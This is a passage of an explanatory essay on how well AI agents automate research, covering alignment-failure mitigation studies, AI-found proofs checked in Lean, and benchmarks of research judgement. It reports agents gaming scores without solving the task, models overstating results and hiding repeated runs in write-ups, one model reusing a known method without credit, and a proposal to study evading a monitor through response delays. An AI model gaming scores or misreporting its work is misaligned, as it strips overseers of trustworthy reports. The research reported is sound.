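The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A strong model that reaches 65% after learning from the teacher has recovered 5 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the people were tuning existing methods while the agents could try anything. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see how each scored on the test data, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test.

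Results on data the agents had not worked with are a fairer measure of the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 when the models judged mathematics answers and 0.47 when they judged code, still double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The method uses the strong model's own opinions to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then corrects the labels accordingly. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so we can learn little about the best method from this trial. They suspect they drew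 out the strong model's opinions badly, but add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using them.

Feedback seems to have mattered more than starting with good ideas. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents working from this pool did much worse. Many ideas that sounded well founded failed in practice, and committing to them wasted computing power that an agent could have redirected after an early bad result. Agents did best when each had a vague starting direction and no fixed workflow. They then tended to check an idea's assumptions with a quick experiment before running a full one.

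Anthropic suggests that many cheap trials might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible for this problem, where each training run took less than two hours, but Anthropic chose the problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation".

### Reducing ten alignment failures

In a second, broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Another version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result more precisely because all ten failures already had public benchmarks.

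Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results from the other agents, then proposed a method and wrote a short paper explaining it. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. They could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

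The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. For one benchmark this is

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of each gap they closed. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved or clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

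| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
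| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

An agent could raise these scores by fitting the benchmarks, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. They then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models behaved better for almost every failure. Petri is the cleaner test because they didn't use it to choose the methods.

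The methods also worked on larger models. The larger model was 4.5 times the size of the original for deception and 4.7 times for power seeking, which was the largest increase. These models were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The breadth of the score also mattered. When agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the result did not carry over to others.

In an early trial on a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is stronger than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on that same audit, while the released model was trained for many other purposes too. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

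### What the human comparison measures

In Anthropic's summary of the deception result, agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Two of those ideas closed 51% and 68% of the gap, so the other four must have averaged about zero ((51 + 68)/6 is 19.8). The best human idea, at 68%, was therefore much closer to the agents' 85% than the 20% average suggests.

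The agents also had many more tries, testing around 150 methods for each failure. The 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, each spent up to eight hours on an idea but could not revise it after a test. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Error of that size could explain part of the agents' lead over the best human idea on deception, but it could hardly explain an improvement of 82 points over the untrained model.

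Humans proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't iterate. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

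Another 30 runs started from a human idea and did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This could mean that the agents' ideas were as good as the researchers', or that the starting point matters little to an agent that can test more than a hundred alternatives.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI gave agents a harder problem that also had a score, which was to match a human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that ordinary RLVR ignores the error messages that software often returns with a failed attempt, while SDPO turns them into more detailed feedback. The model reads the message and then acts as its own teacher, showing which parts of the attempt to change.

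Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even the remaining 15% seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

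Both models overstated what they had achieved. They had repeated nearly identical runs, which makes a useless method more likely to score well by chance, and their write-ups mentioned this barely or not at all. A person would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

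### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional GPU time. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

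The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents struggled more with testing ideas than with coming up with them. Both sets of authors said that the agents' hypotheses resembled the approaches they had tried early in their own work. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed, the most ambitious first. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help,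 which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left. In the agents' own rounds of review, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. The reviews mixed serious criticisms with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

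Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for training. Their results can't show that these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about them but useless for training. A test like *TASTE*, in which models choose between proposals of different quality, better shows whether they can tell good research from bad.

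Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred ways of answering the questions. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims when they found evidence against them, even if it was weak.

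### What separates the successes from the failures

Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that reduced alignment failures and the ones whose papers the authors rejected, so the choice of model can't explain the contrast. The set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of agents working together, but the clearest difference was that only the first group had a score. An agent working on deception could test an idea in half an hour instead of judging beforehand whether it was promising, while an agent studying personas had to decide for itself whether a failed test had refuted its hypothesis or had been too small to be conclusive.

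The agents failed at Epoch's task even though it also had a score. The reason may be the computing needed for each trial more than the total available. Epoch gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, while the 163 methods that agents tried on deception took only about 82 GPU-hours of training in total. With 3,000 GPU-hours, an agent could run 6,000 trials that took half a GPU-hour each, but only 60 that took 50 GPU-hours each. With only 60 trials, it would need to predict which ideas were worth testing. Lin and colleagues improved this kind of prediction by training a model to propose changes to other models, but the agents in Epoch's test had no such training for the task.

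A score also helps more when imperfect ideas earn partial credit. In the weak-to-strong study, published methods left more than three-quarters of the gap unrecovered, so an agent could make measurable progress by combining known techniques and then build on whatever worked. Epoch's score could also reflect small gains, but its agents started from a strong method that was harder to improve. If most changes make no difference, nearly all the variation in scores is noise, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring change is picking mostly by chance.

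The need for a new idea probably made Epoch's task even harder. The agents in the August study mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the survey of earlier research from one sycophancy run, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though one run with the survey and one without is weak evidence. They also had agents accept only methods that a language model judged novel. These runs scored as well as or better than ordinary runs, but in the Petri audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

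Agents can sometimes improve training methods, including the kind Epoch tested. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had agents search for better reinforcement learning algorithms, and the best algorithm they found raised an overall score from the starting algorithm's 47.8 to 52.5. This gain doesn't show that agents can match a particular human discovery.

These limits may also change quickly. On PostTrainBench, where agents have a fixed time to improve small language models, scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026). Epoch also reports that recent models do far better on its task than models from a year earlier would have.

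The contrast between scored and unscored research fits the claim that RLVR favours checkable work, but it can't establish that RLVR is the cause. However an agent was trained, a score helps it while it works, because it can use trial and error in place of judgement. Researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of having a score by giving agents the alignment problems from the August study, hiding the scores until the end, and having each agent choose its best method from the training records alone. If an agent chose nearly as well as one that could see the scores, much of the success would come from judgement, whereas if it chose badly, most would come from trial and error.

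For now, people supply much of that judgement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes agents at AI companies writing code, running experiments and sometimes testing their own ideas, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. This arrangement can still speed up research greatly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR report estimating that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If most of it depends on improving scores, weak judgement will slow AI companies less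 than the two rejected papers suggest.

Alignment research may benefit less from giving agents a score to improve, because someone has to choose the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Even when a benchmark exists, a high score doesn't resolve the problem that Bowkis and colleagues raise about proxies for safe behaviour.

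## Mathematics: conceptual work with an automatic checker

AI research is empirical whether or not it comes with a score, so the agents' successes and failures can't show whether experiments or scores matter more. Mathematics can help separate the two because mathematicians need new ideas and run no experiments, yet a program can check a finished proof. Mathematics requires conceptual thinking, though it is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. AI should be weak at mathematics if it does best where experiments supply the answers, but mathematics should be one of its strongest fields if it does best where a program can check the result.

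### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular choice. Lean is a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs, and its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of verified mathematics.

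To prove in Lean that n² + n is even for every whole number n, you first write the statement and then the proof. The proof might rewrite n² + n as n(n + 1) and show that one factor is even, first when n is even and then when n is odd. A definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic must justify each step. A small program called the kernel checks every step and would reject the proof if you left out the case where n is odd.

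The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version that uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

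Checking the statement can be a large job. The startup Axiom used AI to prove the classification of the "finite simple groups", the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. In other cases, the formal theorem differs from the paper's main result. This was true of about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

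A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the written argument is sound.

Lean also does not check whether a theorem is important. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 passes, just as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would.

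### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion, which is 38,263 too many. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, all lie on one line. It implies that the formula's error for primes below x is less than

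√x · ln x / 8π

for all but small values of x. For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, so volunteers also ran several independently written checkers, all of which accepted the proof.

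*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which credits both Alpöge and Claude. By this account, Alpöge saw that two very different ideas could work together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond what Alpöge could have done alone. An older method for a related problem depends on a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered replacing it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum running up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

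Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result OpenAI had just published. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without an expert guide like Alpöge. Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to try, which partly supports this argument, although that attempt came before some of the ideas Alpöge and Claude later used.

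Mathematicians accepted the proof before they understood it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline seemed insane and that only the Lean code made it credible. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with several AI models, but it still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. The proof is getting simpler. A 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

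### The Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, you give each variable one of k colours. Each constraint links two variables, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find. You choose a colour for one variable, follow the constraints to the rest, and try another colour for the first variable if you reach a conflict.

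The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if even a few constraints have to fail. According to his conjecture, even if you know that some colouring satisfies 99% of the constraints, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies more than 1% when there are enough colours. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. He conjectured the same for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as you like.

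The conjecture has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI-written proof on 6 October 2026, with a formal version in Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a test find errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz recognised neither of the codes she might have expected, and said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction.

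She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known obstacles. The paper was original and correct but badly explained, and the Lean check covers only its correctness.

It is less clear what people contributed during the search. OpenAI names no individuals as authors. Torres summarises reporting that most of the hundreds of results in the October release came from a single prompt, but this result may not be among them. People had certainly supplied the conjecture and decades of related theory. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) also describes three computer scientists who were close enough to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

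### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies all of them. With n variables, trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster algorithms, but their running times still had the form 2^(cn), where c is a fixed number. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

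AI refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI released a refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Here, 2^o(n) means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm is still too slow to settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether problems like 3-SAT have truly fast algorithms.

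Anthropic says that an unreleased Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of AI supplying the central idea. The algorithm also went against the hypothesis, which many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed. Merely repeating what experts believed would not have led a model to look for such an algorithm.

### Are the methods new?

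The three results are strong evidence that language models can do more than carry out methods people already know. Moshkovitz knew the standard codes but did not recognise the new one, and nobody had published a 3-SAT algorithm of the kind that Claude found. Since 2021, critics have made the related claim that these models are "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine text without understanding it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) uses the phrase ironically.

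The Riemann proof draws on an older method and on much of the number theory of the past 50 years, but experts had missed this combination for decades, so it is a new method in any ordinary sense. Human mathematicians also work by combining existing ideas. Marcus doubts that the proof is technically innovative, partly because written versions ran to 250,000 pages and nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it. But the Lean version is much shorter, which suggests that the length is due more to the presentation than to the ideas.

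Another worry is selection, because AI systems attempt many problems and the ones they solve might be the famous problems that happen to suit them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Forecasters had not expected a proof so soon. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was 2035.

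### Experiments or checkability?

AI's success in research is more closely tied to whether the results can be checked than to whether the work uses experiments. Agents outdid researchers on several alignment problems where their work could be scored. Models have also solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, where there is nothing to measure but proofs can be checked. Agents that had to choose and interpret their own experiments, however, wrote papers that experts rejected, even though their questions were empirical.

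Yudkowsky similarly concludes that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI development itself. That goes further than the evidence, because tests in AI development or biology are often much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. Mathematics also has a large written literature and needs no equipment, so checkability isn't its only advantage.

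A checker supplies rewards, shows a model which of its attempts worked, and can convince other people that a result is right. These proofs provide the clearest evidence for the last benefit. Without Lean, almost no one would have believed a 17-million-line proof that nobody understood, and mathematicians might have taken years to decide whether it was correct.

Models can also do good mathematics without a formal checker. More than half of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code, and by mid-November Xena had reported only three retractions among them, all because of a sign error. Other errors may remain, because few people had studied the papers. AI can also find mistakes in ordinary written proofs. On the day that Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within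 about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

These examples suggest that some mathematical skill carries over from formal proof to informal argument. But mathematicians agree on what makes an argument valid, and they can usually settle doubts about a step by writing it out in more detail, whereas there is no such procedure for settling doubts about what a safety test implies.

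### Who chooses the problem?

People had posed all three problems and decided what would count as a solution. Mathlib already contained an expert-approved statement of the Riemann hypothesis. These successes are therefore little evidence of whether AI can choose a question worth years of work, introduce a definition that organises a field, or propose a conjecture that leads other people to new mathematics.

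The search for complicated elliptic curves illustrates the difference. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. If you draw a line through two solutions whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, it usually meets the curve at a third such solution. The rank is, roughly, the number of starting solutions you need to generate all the others in this way. It is hard to find a curve with a high rank, but much easier to confirm that its rank is high. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's website, lists 32 independent solutions for the current record curve, whose equation contains a number with 106 digits.

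People took 18 years to set the last record before AI, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat it in days in 2026, finding curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back in October with a curve of rank at least 32. Its rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon.

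These searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006 (Quanta Magazine, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, November 2026). Another post by theHigherGeometer quotes the mathematician Alvaro Lozano-Robledo, who complained that other people had to reverse-engineer Claude's curves to discover how much they relied on the work of Elkies and Klagsbrun. Claude used the technique very effectively, but another record does not answer the main question, which is whether ranks can grow without limit. Answering it may take a different kind of idea, as the Unique Games proof did.

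There is a little evidence of AI choosing its own problems. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture* (2026), the programmer Dan Abramov describes asking Claude to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. The project took a month of his spare time and produced a Lean proof of a conjecture about factorising the whole numbers of that system. The choice was good in that AI could solve the problem, but the mathematician John Conway had already judged it worth asking when he posed it 50 years earlier.

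Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis produced a different result, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising that a failed attempt contains something worth keeping is part of research judgement, but one example isn't enough to tell how often a model overlooks such a result or overrates a trivial one.

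The new code in the Unique Games proof also shows that AI can invent useful mathematical objects, at least as a means to a stated goal. Whether the code becomes a standard tool depends on what other people do with it. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof exists, and she imagines a future in which mathematicians with vision have AI check and carry out their ideas. Shared libraries also depend on people's choices. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) consider AI remarkably good at proving theorems but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

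### What the proofs say about the training

Mathematics suits RLVR so well that the training very likely played some part in these proofs. But the public accounts mostly describe how people used the models, not which rewards OpenAI and Anthropic used to train them, so they don't show whether RLVR creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Other parts of the process may have mattered as much. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that experts at OpenAI had generated a lot of training data in fields such as optimisation, where he thought the models were especially helpful. He considered them weak at number theory, but that judgement is out of date since the Riemann proof. If he was right about the data, expert examples could explain some of the gains that people attribute to RLVR. Larger base models and longer searches could explain others.

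The Riemann proof is especially hard to attribute to training because Alpöge guided the work for months. The 3-SAT algorithm doesn't have that problem, but it came from a model Anthropic had not released, so outside researchers can't test what RLVR contributed.

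## How models do at judging proposals and conceptual arguments

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can check whether a philosophical objection is good or whether a safety project deserves four months of work. Two tests released in August 2026 use expert opinion as the standard. The Conceptual Reasoning Index mostly measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of experts, and the best scores have risen steadily since late 2024. TASTE tests whether models can identify which of two research proposals experienced researchers preferred, and most do about as well as chance.

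### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines conceptual questions much as Carlsmith defines conceptual research, but adds that people can make progress on them by debating arguments. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, is the right theory of ethics, so researchers can't mark a model's answer as right or wrong. But people on both sides can often agree on how strong a particular objection is. One objection is that utilitarianism struggles with cases where the amount of well-being is infinite. This is a sensible objection to a general defence of the theory, but nearly irrelevant to a defence that covers only finite cases.

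Cooper and colleagues therefore collected texts that each take a position, along with critiques of them, and rated the critiques by hand. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on how central the point it attacked was, how well the attack succeeded, how accurate and clear the critique was, and how good it was overall.

One text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from two factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. It scored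 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, now an old model, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

The current version of this test, LMCA, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. A model that rated every argument 0.1 too low would lose no points, because correlation measures only how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

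A model may be able to score well without following the arguments. In the earlier version of the dataset, language models wrote about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak. The research team's long critiques had a recognisable style and were almost always strong. A model could therefore often guess a critique's rating from who had written it.

### Consistency and decision theory

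The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a project of Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and two other tests make up 20% each (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that some AI system will be conscious by 2040, but in a separate conversation gives a 35% chance that one will be conscious by then and that most philosophers will agree that it is. The model has contradicted itself, because two things can't be more likely to both happen than either one is alone. The index uses 567 checks that the researchers approved by hand, out of nearly 14,000 that a model generated.

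DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. They concern situations where someone has accurately predicted the model's behaviour or where the model deals with copies of itself. For example, suppose you and an exact copy of yourself each choose whether to cooperate. You each get $10 if you both cooperate and $4 if you both refuse. If only one of you refuses, that one gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because you get more by refusing whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the copy will almost certainly choose as you do, and $10 is better than $4. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but a question about what each theory recommends has a correct answer.

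Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score on the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Models probably have little room to improve on the decision theory questions, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. If Opus 5 scored about 97 on them, its weighted average on the other two tests was about 68, compared with a ceiling of about 89.

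Scores have risen roughly in a straight line, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the ceiling on LMCA in about another year. However, the index measures only how well models judge existing arguments. The researchers have also had models write new critiques for another model to rate, but have not yet added this to the index.

### Choosing between safety proposals

For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals by full-time researchers for four-month AI safety projects. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, then discarded some questions and added their own, which left 45. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals and kept the best of every four, and an AI agent then narrowed the remaining 20 to three. One of the resulting 135 proposals was to measure whether an AI working inside a monitoring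 system could use clues such as response delays to evade the monitor.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each question's proposals, spending about six minutes on each proposal. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about four more minutes per proposal, and revised their scores. They also said how confident they were.

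The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

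Most of the time, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion helped only when they ended up strongly confident, and the 83% figure comes from just 18 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both judgements after discussion. This left 166 pairs, most of which combined proposals for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs, and one researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of them. Scores from researchers outside the discussion matched the preferred answers 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of human performance. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that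 condition.

### What a score of 60% means

Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal.

Fable 5 was also the highest scorer of 19 models. Random guessing on each pair would typically give 19 models scores ranging from about 40% to 60%, and the actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, the leader on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scored 51%. The ranking therefore shows very little about which models have better judgement.

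There are some signs that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. Most other models showed no such improvement.

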